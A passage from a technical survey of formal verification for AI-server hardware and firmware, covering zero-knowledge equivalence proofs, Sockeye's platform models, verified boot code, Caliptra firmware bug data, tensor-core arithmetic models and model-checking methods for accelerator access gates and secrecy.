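The first equation means that every literal of $C_0$ except possibly $x$ also appears in $R$, and the second does the same for $C_1$ and $\neg x$. The verifier tests such equations at a random point, where two different polynomials almost certainly have different values. The prover then shows that the last clause is empty. The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause, but not which clauses the prover combined.

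Luo and colleagues tried this on formulas from Linux kernel drivers and Intel cryptography modules, among others. Memory is the main limit. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for formulas from a 2002 solver competition, with 32 GB of memory for each party. It completed 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. They raised the number completed to 357 by grouping resolution steps into chains of 16, so that the prover stores fewer intermediate clauses. They chose old problems partly because newer ones tend to have much larger proofs.

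Both systems hide the proof but publish the formula, and for a hardware certificate the formula contains the design. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues (2023), in *ZKSMT*, extend the approach to formulas with arithmetic and say that zero-knowledge proofs can hide the formula as well. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, object that hiding the whole formula makes the result worthless. A dishonest vendor could add the contradictory clauses $x$ and $\neg x$ and then truthfully prove that the formula has no solution, whatever the circuit does.

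Their solution is to split the miter's formula into a public part, for the specification and the comparison, and a secret part, for the vendor's circuit. The verifier makes four checks:

- The public part matches the specification.
- The whole formula has no solution.
- The secret part has a solution by itself, so it contains no planted contradiction.
- The two parts share only the circuit's input and output wires.

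These checks still seem to leave a gap. If the specification is an AND gate and a faulty secret circuit always outputs 0, the two differ only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the vendor adds a secret clause that fixes the first input at 0. The whole formula then has no solution, the secret part still has one, and the added clause uses only shared wires, so all four checks pass even though the circuit is wrong. Shen and colleagues consider a sale in which the buyer eventually receives the design and could find the extra clause. An accelerator vendor would want to keep the design secret permanently, so it would also have to prove that the secret clauses describe a real circuit.

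The time and memory required are a more obvious problem. With 80 GB of memory for each party, a proof took 3.3 seconds for a 4-bit adder, 53 seconds for a 4-bit multiplier, 7 minutes for a 5-bit multiplier and 69 minutes for a 6-bit one. At that rate, an 8-bit multiplier would take several days and might run out of memory first. The S-box of the AES cipher, a small table that replaces one byte with another, took 83 minutes. An optimisation made the proofs up to 2.88 times faster but revealed more about the proofs' structure. Even with it, the 4-bit multiplier took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver needed with the design visible.

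The method handles comparisons much faster than multiplication, taking 14 seconds for a 10-bit comparator. This is encouraging for accelerators, because a rule that keeps the host out of a range of addresses consists largely of comparisons. But the method works only on circuits without memory, and the rule also depends on stored settings such as the boundaries of the protected region. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a larger design into modules and checking the logic between its registers. The vendor would then have to publish a specification for each module, which would reveal some of the design's structure.

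A vendor with many customers would also have to repeat the proof. In both ZKUNSAT and Shen and colleagues' protocol, the verifier holds a secret key, and a prover who knew it could cheat. Someone who reads a recording of the exchange can't tell whether the two parties colluded, so each customer has to run the protocol or trust somebody who did. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention a non-interactive alternative, ZK-ProVer, with which a vendor could give every customer the same proof, but in some configurations it needed about ten times as much memory as ZKUNSAT.

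## Proofs for firmware

A proof can travel with a firmware binary, but somebody first has to decide what to prove, and that is harder for firmware than for a kernel. When a program calls *retype* in seL4, the kernel changes its own data structures, and the rules of C determine the result of each line. Firmware spends much of its time changing hardware, and the rules of C don't describe what the hardware does in response. Here are two lines of much simplified firmware:

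```
owner = SECURE
lock = 1
```

Before starting a proof about firmware, an engineer needs a model of the hardware it controls, and usually has to build that model from a manual written in English. In an ordinary program, `owner = SECURE; lock = 1;` stores two numbers. If `owner` and `lock` are device registers, the second assignment may stop anyone from changing `owner` until the next reset. The reset then clears both registers, so "`owner` is SECURE" is false until the firmware runs again. Another processor may also write to `owner` between the two assignments. If `lock` is a fuse, its value survives every reset and can never go back to 0.

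### The processors underneath the kernel

Fiedler, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying the de facto OS of a production SoC*, tried to build such a model for the i.MX 8X, an NXP chip designed for cars. Its four main cores typically run Linux. The chip also has a system controller, a security co-processor, a signal processor, a graphics processor and several smaller cores, all of which can access memory directly or start transfers to and from it. The researchers call this collection the "de facto operating system" because it does jobs that people usually attribute to the kernel.

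NXP's documentation was often ambiguous about the facts the researchers needed. It did not make clear what protects the two controllers that configure isolation for the rest of the chip, or which addresses the network adapter can reach. The adapter accepts 32-bit addresses, so the researchers assumed it could reach the whole lower 4 GB, which might include the kernel's page tables. Overestimating what a device can do keeps a proof sound, but it can make the proof fail for a secure system.

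Some behaviour depends on hardware outside the component. For example, pins on the edge of the circuit board determine which interface the Wi-Fi module uses, so a model of the module alone is incomplete. Even the well-documented parts take a lot of work to specify. One specification of a restricted subset of Arm's memory-management unit took about 480 lines.

### Turning manuals into models

The same group at ETH Zürich later built a tool for this job. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann et al., 2026) presents a language for describing the hardware, the firmware's settings and the security property together. Each component has some state and a list of requests it can handle. The engineer writes `any` wherever an attacker may choose a value or the manual is unclear, and a solver looks for choices that violate the property.

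Their main example is ThunderX-1, a 48-core server processor. Arm's TrustZone feature divides the machine into a Secure and a Non-Secure world, and a controller in front of the memory decides which world may access which addresses. Firmware can define four regions, each with a start, an end and an attribute. The researchers asked whether Non-Secure code could change Secure memory in two requests. The solver found that it could, because the registers that define the regions had no access check of their own. Marvell, the current vendor, confirmed the flaw, found it in its current OCTEON processors too, and issued a fix.

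The researchers then added the missing check to a simplified model and proved by induction that no number of requests could break the property. If $P$ is the protected range of addresses, their invariant is

$\forall i:\ \mathrm{attr}_i \in \{\mathrm{EMPTY}, \mathrm{SECURE}\} \ \vee\ [\mathrm{start}_i, \mathrm{end}_i] \cap P = \emptyset$

Each region is unused, is accessible only to the Secure world, or does not overlap $P$. The solver checks the usual three conditions on an invariant. Platform invariants tend to be easy to find because most just state which settings must not change.

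The group modelled eight platforms and completed four proofs on three of them.

| Platform | What the proof shows | Condition or simplification |
|---|---|---|
| ThunderX-1 | Firmware can use the compression engine without letting it modify unrelated data | One channel only; a much simplified IOMMU |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 | The DMA engine and Non-Secure code on core 0 cannot reach a protected range | Core 1 is off; the model departs from the manual on one point |
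| Raspberry Pi Pico 2 | Only Secure code on core 0 can reach a protected range | The chip treats every access by core 1 as Non-Secure |
| Zynq UltraScale+ | A range of memory stays isolated even if Secure DMA drivers have bugs | Firmware has set a lock that lasts until reboot |

These results depend on the manual's accuracy, as the Pico 2 shows. Its manual said that privileged Non-Secure code could change the DMA engine's security level, and Sockeye found an attack that used this. On a real board, the chip silently ignored the write, so the researchers corrected the model. The first Pico 2 proof therefore relies on their test instead of the manual. This error was harmless because the chip was safer than the manual described. If a chip is less safe than its manual describes, Sockeye will produce a valid proof about the chip in the manual rather than the real one, and nothing in the process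 will reveal the mistake. The proofs also assume that the model translates the manual accurately and that the parts left out have no security-critical behaviour.

For AI servers, the most relevant platform is ASPEED's AST2600, which many servers use as their board controller. Its built-in network adapter always counts as a Secure device and can read and write Secure memory. Fiedler and colleagues tested a configuration that confines the Non-Secure world, but it requires the network driver to run in the Secure world. The driver then becomes part of the trusted computing base, which is undesirable because it handles traffic from outside. They did not complete a proof for this chip.

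NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, which combines Arm cores with a GPU, was the hardest to model. Its firmware can divide memory into regions in several ways, and the access rights are implementation-defined where the regions overlap. Sockeye found that some incorrect settings bypass TrustZone.

Building a model takes mostly human effort, since the solver needed at most about 15 seconds for the inductive step of each proof. Bachelor's and master's students wrote many of the models and could start within a few weeks, but Fiedler and colleagues do not yet consider it feasible to transcribe and analyse a whole manual of several thousand pages. An outsider also needs to obtain the manual, and the group got the one for the ThunderX-1 under a non-disclosure agreement.

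### Proofs about boot code and whole devices

Sockeye checks settings but not the program that makes them. In 2018, Byron Cook and colleagues reported a proof about such a program, the initial boot code in AWS data centres. They used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to prove that the code is memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Boot code gets values from devices and its memory layout from a linker script, so they had to extend CBMC to handle both. CBMC can also check that no loop runs past the search limit, and if it succeeds, the result covers every run of the code.

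Memory-safe boot code can still measure the wrong firmware. DICE*, which Zhe Tao and colleagues published in 2021, is a verified implementation of the DICE measured-boot standard that Caliptra follows. Tao and colleagues proved it functionally correct, memory-safe, and resistant to certain timing attacks. When the code derives $C_1$ from $C_0$, functional correctness means that it computes exactly the value in the specification. The proof also covers the code that creates the device's certificates, where a small formatting error could make a verifier misread the device's identity. The verified version was about as small and as fast as an unverified one.

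The researchers ran DICE* on an STM32H753 microcontroller, which is also one of Sockeye's eight platforms. Using the chip's original manual, Sockeye rediscovered a known fault in the read protection for a region of its flash memory. The DICE* theorem is about code, so the fault does not contradict it, but anyone who keeps a secret in such a chip needs to know both results.

Knox and its successor Parfait, by Anish Athalye and colleagues, cover the firmware and circuit of a small security device with one theorem. The specification is a short program that lists the device's operations, such as "sign this message". The proof compares two situations. In one, the adversary controls the real circuit's input wires and watches its output wires on every clock cycle. In the other, the adversary interacts with an emulator $E$, which has to imitate those wires but can only call the operations in the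 specification. The theorem requires

$\mathrm{view}_A(\text{circuit running firmware}) = \mathrm{view}_A(E^{\text{specification}})$

for every adversary $A$. Since $E$ never sees the secret key, nothing on the wires can reveal more about the key than the specified outputs do. This rules out a wrong answer, a leftover value on a wire and a secret-dependent delay all at once.

Knox proved this for the whole device in one step. Parfait splits the proof into levels, so it can reuse the verified compiler CompCert for the step from source code to machine code. One of the devices verified with Parfait signs messages and runs on Ibex, the processor design that OpenTitan uses. Its 40-line specification covers 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description. The result is strong, but the device handles one request at a time and no other processors can access its memory, whereas a root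 of trust in a server has more commands and more processors with access to its memory.

### From Rocq to a microcontroller

Engineers can also write firmware directly in a proof assistant. The difficulty is that programs generated from proof assistants usually need large support libraries, while a secure microcontroller may have 50 KB of memory. Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, solve this with a small virtual machine called Encore! that runs code extracted from Rocq. They write the firmware as a single function,

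$\mathrm{step} : \mathrm{State} \times \mathrm{Event} \to \mathrm{State} \times \mathrm{list\ Effect}$

The function `step` takes the current state and an event, such as an incoming message or a button press. It returns the new state and a list of effects, such as "display this amount". Unverified code then carries out those effects. Because `step` doesn't interact with the hardware directly, engineers can prove properties of it by ordinary induction.

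Researchers proved properties of eight small programs, using 35 to 313 lines of proof for each. The program most similar to server firmware manages updates in two storage slots. Its proof shows that an update never rolls back to an older version and that one slot always contains valid firmware. Another program keeps a counter for PIN attempts and never raises it unless someone has entered the right PIN. All eight programs fit in the target chip's memory. Code from CertiRocq, a compiler with a largely verified path from Rocq, ran out of memory on the larger inputs.

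Much must still be trusted, including Rocq's extraction program, the Encore! compiler and virtual machine, the Rust compiler, and the code that receives events and performs effects. Hash functions and other cryptographic operations are axioms in Rocq, and the engineer links each one to Rust code by hand. The correctness of the Encore! compiler is still a conjecture. Bergeron and Gorna state it precisely and outline a proof, but that proof would not show that the virtual machine's Rust code matches its mathematical description. A bug in any of these components could let the device roll back its firmware even though the theorem about `step` is true.

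Speed is another limit. Most of the programs executed 155 to 589 times as many instructions as handwritten Rust. That is probably fast enough for deciding whether to accept an update, but not for managing a GPU's memory. The eight programs ran on an emulator, and only a separate toy application for signing transactions ran on a real device.

The platform's designers can publish a list of theorems that developers must prove about every application, such as "the device signs nothing outside an approved state", and the platform accepts only applications that come with the proofs. A developer who forgets a check then finds out before the firmware ships. The same requirement would be useful for larger firmware.

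### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra and OpenTitan, both open and in production, are a good test of how far these methods have spread. Each has formal proofs for some parts. OpenTitan's developers run model checkers on circuit blocks such as the alert handler and the interrupt controller. In the Galápagos project, a Carnegie Mellon University team verified cryptographic code for OpenTitan, including code for the chip's arithmetic accelerator. Caliptra's hardware repository contains formal properties for several cryptographic blocks, including the SHA-512 and elliptic-curve engines.

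These proofs cover only components with a mathematical definition. They don't cover the rest of the firmware, which has to determine which callers' commands to execute and in which order. Caliptra's main firmware alone implements over 100 commands, which other parts of the chip send through a shared mailbox. The hardware controls who can use the mailbox, but the firmware has to check whether a caller may issue a given command.

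MacDonald and colleagues provide data on the bugs in this kind of firmware. They built Mjolnir, a set of AI agents that search for vulnerabilities in roots of trust. One agent surveys the project and summarises its trust boundaries. Others read one source file each and report suspected bugs. A reviewer agent then tries to reject each report, and another agent tries to reproduce the remaining bugs as tests in the project's own test system. A test counts only if it leaves the production code unchanged.

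To measure what Mjolnir misses, they collected 34 security-relevant bugs that Caliptra's developers fixed in its core firmware after the March 2026 release. They count a bug as security-relevant if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security goals, or if the code lacks a countermeasure the project requires. The table groups the weakness classes they assigned to these bugs.

| Class of weakness | Bugs | Rule that a proof would need |
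|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 5 | Which callers may issue each command |
| Faulty authentication | 4 | What proves an identity, and for which device |
| Faulty signature or tag checks | 3 | Which data a valid signature or tag covers |
| Check-then-use races | 3 | Checked data stays unchanged until use |
| Other errors in permissions or data origin | 4 | Who may change each setting, and which data to verify |
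| Weak or misused keys and random numbers | 4 | Which values are acceptable for each purpose |
| Secrets not erased | 4 | When each secret must be gone |
| Wrong order, control flow or error handling | 5 | Which steps may follow each other |
| Memory errors | 2 | Memory safety, possibly with tighter limits |

The top four rows contain the 15 bugs that MacDonald and colleagues identify as depending on the project's trust boundaries. A memory-safety proof would have excluded at most two of the 34 bugs, and perhaps neither. Caliptra's firmware is in Rust, which already prevents most memory errors. A read that goes past the entries currently in use can also be memory-safe, as long as it stays inside the array.

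A simplified command shows why memory safety helps so little. Caller $u$ asks the firmware to start a transfer of $n$ bytes at address $a$:

```
transfer(u, a, n):
    if level[u] != PRIVILEGED: return ERROR
    if range(a, n) not in allowed[u]: return ERROR
    start_dma(a, n)
```

If the programmer forgets both checks, the function is still memory-safe, because it only passes two numbers to a device. The device then overwrites whatever is at that address. To catch this, the proof needs a written access rule:

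$\text{firmware starts } (u,a,n) \Rightarrow \mathrm{level}(u) = \mathrm{PRIVILEGED} \wedge [a, a+n) \subseteq \mathrm{allowed}(u)$

Each rule is short, but someone has to write one for every command, and a person who forgot a check in the code could also forget it in the specification. Forbidding every command by default reduces this danger, because the proof for a new command fails until someone specifies who may use it.

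To rule out check-then-use races, a proof has to model an adversary that can act between any two steps. Suppose firmware checks an image in memory that another processor can write, then loads it. If the model runs the check and the load with nothing in between, the proof will succeed even though an attacker can replace the image after the check. The specification also needs a separate rule for erasure, because relating only inputs to outputs does not rule out a key left behind in memory.

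Mjolnir found 10 of the 34 bugs with the AI model Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best of the simpler agents found 7 and 12 with the same models. With Flash, Mjolnir's auditing agents noticed 18 of the bugs, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Both runs missed ten of the bugs that maintainers fixed without a public advisory, mostly because recognising them required knowing an outside standard or what the hardware keeps across a reset. The same facts make firmware hard to specify. In five scans of the same firmware with Flash, 16 of 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

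The scans also found new bugs. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings across Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a firmware project for roots of trust that check a server's other components. The number of separate bugs is smaller because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of Caliptra's main firmware, and the researchers did not merge duplicates between scans. In three of those scans, 24 confirmed findings came from about 16 distinct places in the code.

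MacDonald and colleagues withhold the details until the projects have fixed the bugs, so outsiders cannot sort the 64 findings by class. However, 56 of them were in Rust firmware, 3 in C firmware and 5 in OpenTitan's circuit description. Since Rust already excludes the usual memory errors, most of the findings seem likely to resemble the 34 known bugs.

Mjolnir's agents work from an informal specification of each project's threats and trust boundaries, at most 90 lines long. When the researchers removed the specification, the share of reports on Caliptra's main firmware that experts judged correct fell from 100% to 76%. Without it, the agents reported documented trust-boundary conventions as security holes.

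The Caliptra maintainers also disagreed with each other. On the 56 findings that at least two of them labelled, they agreed in only 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. One reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, while the main reviewer gave more weight to missing countermeasures. The researchers resolved 20 of the 26 disputes in favour of the finding. The maintainers would have to settle such questions in writing before anyone could prove the firmware secure.

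### Accelerator firmware

NVIDIA has adopted SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. Developers attach contracts to their code, and solvers try to prove that the code satisfies them. AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, reports that a small NVIDIA team converted two security-sensitive programs from C to SPARK in a three-month trial in 2018. By 2022, NVIDIA had trained more than fifty developers. The reported uses include boot ROMs, the code that authenticates GPU firmware, and parts of an isolation kernel.

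This is encouraging, since errors in these components do the most damage. But "written in SPARK" covers several levels of proof. A common target is the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and accesses outside an array. Developers who write the contracts can also prove access rules or full functional correctness. The Caliptra bugs suggest that proving only the absence of run-time errors would miss most of what goes wrong in a root of trust. To judge a particular GPU, a customer would need to know which firmware images contain SPARK code and what their contracts require, and the H100's GSP firmware comes without this information.

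Gu and colleagues studied the H100 as outsiders and worked out most of the driver's side of the protocol by recording what the driver exchanged with the GPU. From one master secret, the driver derives six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, with separate keys for each direction and for kernel and user programs. When the GPU reports a memory fault, the GSP encrypts the report before it leaves protected memory. To wipe memory that a program has freed, the driver sends signed commands, and SEC2 is supposed to verify the signature before acting on them.

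An engineer could turn these observations into a partial specification, for example that the driver never places an unencrypted payload in a shared buffer. The driver's source is available, so a proof is possible in principle, but it would cover only what the driver sends. Whether SEC2 checks the signature correctly and then clears every word depends on firmware that the researchers could not inspect.

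Gu and colleagues could not always tell which processor does a job. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 switches on the confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but an NVIDIA presentation assigns both tasks to the FSP. The discrepancy matters for a proof, which has to be about a particular program, although Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to users because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. How NVIDIA installs and updates SEC2's firmware is also unknown. NVIDIA's CUDA software launches the tenant's computations from a closed part of the driver, so the researchers could only make informed guesses about what the GPU encrypts at that step.

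The study found weaknesses in the visible part. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its notifications to the driver are unprotected, and an attacker on the host could alter them. The researchers could not explain this choice and asked NVIDIA to clarify it. With a published specification, they could have checked whether the driver tolerates a false notification or the designers overlooked the possibility.

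## Proofs for accelerator circuits

Even perfect firmware can't protect a tenant if the circuit guarding the accelerator's protected memory lets the host access it. An accelerator's circuits include arithmetic units, which multiply and add numbers, and control logic, which decides where each request goes and whether to allow it. An arithmetic error gives a tenant wrong results, while a control error can expose the tenant's data to others. Engineers use different methods to prove the two kinds of logic correct.

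### Arithmetic and its reference model

For an arithmetic unit, the specification is usually a reference model, a short program that computes the right answer for every input. An equivalence check uses a miter to look for an input on which the RTL and the model give different answers. The RTL often produces its answer several clock cycles after the input, so the check has to compare outputs from different cycles.

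Testing can't replace this check. The basic operation of an AI accelerator is a dot product added to a running total,

$d = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + a_3b_3 + a_4b_4 + c$

Eight 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total make $8 \times 16 + 32 = 160$ input bits, so there are $2^{160}$ possible inputs. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ of them per second would need more than $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

Random tests can miss a rare error. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a lookup table lacked five entries. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would trigger the error, and set aside $475 million to deal with it. Formal proofs about arithmetic later became routine at Intel. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had used them as the main way to check the Core i7's execution units, and had dropped coverage-driven testing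 entirely for those units. The work took about twenty person-years.

Arm has applied similar methods to whole instructions. Its ISA-Formal project, which Alastair Reid and colleagues described in 2016, translated Arm's architecture manuals into a form that model checkers could compare with the RTL. Arm used it on eight processors and found bugs in all of them, including some that would have been hard to find by simulation. ISA-Formal was mainly a way to find bugs, and didn't give a complete proof of each processor.

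Solvers handle small multipliers well. Gemmini is an open accelerator design with a 16-by-16 grid of identical processing elements, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a total. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the solver Z3 to show that a short description of one element agrees with a model extracted from its RTL on all $2^{60}$ inputs. Trying those inputs at a billion per second would take 36 years, but the proof took about 25 milliseconds. Since the elements are identical, one proof covers all 256, but not the wires between them.

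Larger multipliers are much harder to verify. A 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand (its significant digits), so multiplying two significands requires adding 576 one-bit products. Two correct circuits can add these in different orders. Few of their internal signals then match, so a solver that works bit by bit has little to compare before the final output. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) reports that such solvers time out on this multiplication and on the combined operation $a \cdot b + c$. Its proof in Lean replaces this sum of one-bit products with one multiplication of natural numbers, which ordinary algebra can handle. The proof then shows that the circuit rounds every finite result correctly.

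Engineers can also use an equivalence checker to show that the RTL matches a simpler model, and a proof assistant to show that the model meets its mathematical specification. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025) cites a 2022 proof of a chained multiply-add circuit by Russinoff and colleagues that combined the two methods.

### What NVIDIA's tensor cores compute

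An equivalence check needs a reference model, and NVIDIA hasn't published a complete one for its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. In its documentation, NVIDIA describes the order of additions and the rounding as "unspecified". The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic can't supply these details, because tensor cores don't follow it.

Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, worked out a model for three generations: Volta, Turing and Ampere. They wrote down candidate designs as formulas, used a solver to find inputs on which two candidates gave different answers, and ran those inputs on real GPUs. On Volta and Turing, the surviving model works as follows:

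1. Multiply the four pairs exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the four products and the total.
3. Shift the other significands right to line up with it, and discard every bit that falls off the end.
4. Add the five significands, with three extra bits at the top to hold carries.
5. Convert the sum back to floating point.

Five 24-bit numbers can add up to almost $5 \times 2^{24}$. This is more than $2^{26}$ but less than $2^{27}$, so two extra bits are too few and three are enough. Earlier researchers had predicted three from this calculation, but the test inputs they found needed only two. In about 73 seconds, the solver cvc5 found inputs that needed three. Ampere adds nine terms and should need four extra bits, but neither cvc5 nor Z3 found inputs to confirm this within six hours.

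The solver also helped correct an earlier finding about rounding. Researchers had concluded from hand-written tests that tensor cores round towards zero. For $2 - 2^{-40}$, rounding towards zero gives $2 - 2^{-23}$, the nearest smaller number the format can represent. The tensor core gives 2, because the shift in step 3 discards the $2^{-40}$ term.

These details affect software too. One method for getting more precise results from tensor cores was designed to improve on an older one by doing some of its additions outside the cores. In under five minutes, the solver found an input on which the newer method gives 1 while the older one gives $1 + 2^{-23}$, which is closer to the true answer. The newer method may still be better on most inputs.

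Valpey and colleagues ruled out candidate models by testing three GPUs, so the surviving model is not guaranteed to match the hardware on all $2^{160}$ inputs. Only someone with the RTL could prove that it does. If NVIDIA ran the equivalence check against this model, any difference would mean either a bug in the chip or a mistake in the model.

### A gate for a tenant's memory requests

Control circuits have fewer numbers to multiply, but small mistakes in them can do more damage. Suppose an accelerator has 256 memory addresses and a tenant may use only 64 to 127. A request gives a first address `addr` and a length `len`, and a gate decides whether to let it through:

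```
grant = (addr >= 64) and (addr + len <= 128)
```

If the circuit adds with 8 bits, this check is wrong. A model checker uses the solver to search for a granted request that touches an address outside the tenant's range, and finds, for example, `addr = 240` and `len = 32`. The true sum is 272, but 8 bits hold only 0 to 255, so the circuit computes $272 - 256 = 16$. Since 16 is less than 128, the gate lets the tenant use addresses 240 to 255, which belong to someone else.

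Extending each number with a leading zero bit before the addition fixes the error. The largest possible sum is $255 + 255 = 510$, which fits in 9 bits. The solver then proves that no bad request exists. The gate decides in a single step, so the proof is complete and covers all 65,536 requests.

In this small example, random testing would find the bug quickly, since 22,623 of the 65,536 requests wrap round and pass. With 32-bit addresses and 12-bit lengths, only about one random request in two million wraps. The solver doesn't rely on chance to find the bug, but it needs a correct specification. If the engineer writes the property with the same 8-bit sum as the gate, the property contains the same mistake and the solver finds no violation.

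### From a bounded search to an invariant

A real gate can't have the number 128 built into it, because different tenants get different amounts of memory. Firmware writes the upper limit into a register `hi`, then sets a lock bit that should keep the limit fixed until the next reset:

```
if write_hi and lock == 0: hi = value
if set_lock: lock = 1
```

Suppose the firmware has set `hi` to 128 and `lock` to 1 before the tenant's first request. We want to prove that `hi` stays at 128 however long the tenant runs.

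Bounded model checking finds no violation from this state, but it can't prove the claim for runs of every length. If a designer had left in a debug timer that clears the lock after 1,000 steps, the search would have to cover all 1,000 steps to find the problem, which can be infeasible for large circuits. Ganesan and Nuthakki (2019), in *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification*, cite a case where bounded model checking of a large multicore chip reached about 30 clock cycles in 24 hours. At a billion cycles per second, that covers 30 nanoseconds of operation. They also describe a hidden malicious circuit that activates only after a particular sequence of 256 instructions, which such a short search would almost certainly miss.

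Induction covers runs of any length, but it fails here at first because, as with the wiping controller, the property alone is too weak. The state with `hi = 128` and `lock = 0` satisfies the property, but one write can change `hi` to 255. The real circuit never reaches this state, so the failure is a false alarm. Ganesan and Nuthakki give a similar example with a memory that stores a check bit beside each word. If the tool can start from any state, it can start with a word whose check bit is already wrong and report an error that the circuit could never produce.

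A common improvement, $k$-induction, assumes that the property has held for $k$ states in a row. It doesn't help here, because the unlocked circuit could sit idle for $k$ steps and then accept the write. The invariant has to include the lock bit:

$I:\ \mathrm{hi} = 128 \wedge \mathrm{lock} = 1$

Now every step preserves $I$, since the circuit ignores writes while `lock` is 1 and nothing sets `lock` back to 0. If the designer had left the debug timer in, the induction would fail at the step where the timer clears the lock, and the engineer would find the flaw without searching 1,000 steps.

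IC3 can find the missing condition by itself. It keeps a list of formulas $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, where each $F_i$ describes at least all the states that the circuit can reach within $i$ steps. They satisfy

$F_0 = \mathrm{Start}, \qquad F_i \Rightarrow F_{i+1}, \qquad F_i(s) \wedge \mathrm{Step}(s,s') \Rightarrow F_{i+1}(s')$

For the gate, $F_1$ begins as just `hi = 128`. IC3 uses the solver to find a state in $F_1$ from which one step breaks the property, and gets the unlocked state. It then checks whether any state in $F_0$ leads to this one. None does, because the circuit starts locked and no step unlocks it. Before excluding the state, IC3 drops every detail that the check didn't depend on, which leaves `lock = 0`. It can then exclude all unlocked states at once by adding `lock = 1` to $F_1$. The same condition holds in $F_2$, the two formulas become equal, and the search ends with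 the invariant above. Isenberg and Wehrheim's circuit certificates are invariants of this kind.

With the debug timer, IC3 would instead work backwards one timer value at a time until it reached the start, then report a real failure. This can take a long time, and IC3 also performs poorly when the invariant has to describe the contents of a large memory buffer.

### Two copies of the circuit

The gate's invariant shows which addresses a tenant can reach, but data can also leak in other ways. A shared unit might keep one tenant's number in a register and use it in the next tenant's calculation. Engineers rule this out with the two-copy method for secrecy, in which a model checker has to prove that two copies of the circuit with different secrets always give the same public outputs.

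*SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes why ordinary IC3 is slow at this. IC3 excludes sets of states one at a time, and each set is a simple combination of bit values. To show that a 32-bit register $r$ is equal in both copies, it has to exclude, for every bit, the case where the first copy has 1 and the second has 0, and the reverse. That makes 64 exclusions for one register, and a processor has many registers. IC3 also proves the same things separately for each copy.

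Tan and colleagues gave every register an extra bit that is 1 whenever the two copies differ, so one exclusion can replace 64. They also made the tool swap the copies in each result and add the swapped version without proving it again, which is valid because the copies are identical.

They tried this on ten open designs with a one-hour limit. Eight proofs finished, 2.0 to 49.3 times faster than with the better of two ordinary tools and 16.5 times faster on average. For a secure enclave with encryption hardware, the time fell from 92 seconds to about 2. The extra bits alone sometimes slowed the proof. With one version of them, the proof for a cache timed out, although the unmodified tool had finished it in 24 minutes. The same version with the copies swapped took under 3 minutes. The other two designs, a floating-point multiplier and a divider, timed out with every tool.

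These proofs show that secret values don't affect when an operation finishes, which is a fairly narrow property. None of the ten designs has this property for all inputs, so the researchers restricted the inputs. For one small processor, they allowed only certain instructions and no branches. A proof that a processor never reveals secrets through its timing would have to specify the allowed programs much more fully.

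Another method, information-flow tracking, marks each wire that may depend on a secret. If no public output is ever marked, the secret can't reach the public outputs. The method can raise false alarms because its marking rules are conservative. For example, $x \oplus x$ is always 0, but simple rules still mark it as secret when $x$ is. Two-copy checking doesn't have this problem because it compares the actual outputs.

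### How large a circuit the tools can handle

The table compares some of the largest complete proofs in these studies with attempts that fell short.

| Design | Gates | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | 1.2 million in two copies | Secrets don't affect timing, for restricted inputs | Complete proof in 1.9 seconds |
| Rocket processor | 124,000 in two copies | Secrets don't affect timing, for restricted inputs | Complete proof in 1.8 seconds |
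| Rocket processor core | 320,000, including the checking logic | Each ordinary instruction does what the specification requires | No violation within 40 cycles, apart from one bug, after 86 hours |
| Floating-point multiplier | 18,000 in two copies | Secrets don't affect timing, for restricted inputs | Proved for 15 cycles in an hour |
| NVIDIA's open accelerator, undivided | 16 million | Equal inputs give equal outputs | No answer in 12 hours |

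The number of gates is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The enclave has over 60 times as many gates as the multiplier, but its proof took 2 seconds, while the multiplier's was unfinished after an hour. Rocket appears twice because one property was easy to prove and the other was not. The easy one concerns only when instructions finish, while the other also concerns every value they compute and everything they write to memory.

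The enclave has roughly 600,000 gates in each copy. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so even allowing for several transistors per gate and a lot of memory, the H100 is thousands of times larger. Much of it consists of repeated blocks, so there are far fewer different circuits to prove than its size suggests, but someone still has to prove that the blocks are connected correctly.

### NVIDIA's open accelerator and open GPUs

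NVIDIA has published the RTL of one accelerator, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), for other companies to build into their chips. It is a much smaller design than the H100, but outsiders can study its circuits.

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, examined a control module that receives every configuration request and forwards it to the right part of the accelerator. In simulation, an AI-assisted workflow sent the module 31 requests. The module accepted all of them and forwarded 30 to working units, including several that control memory transfers. The other went to an unused address.

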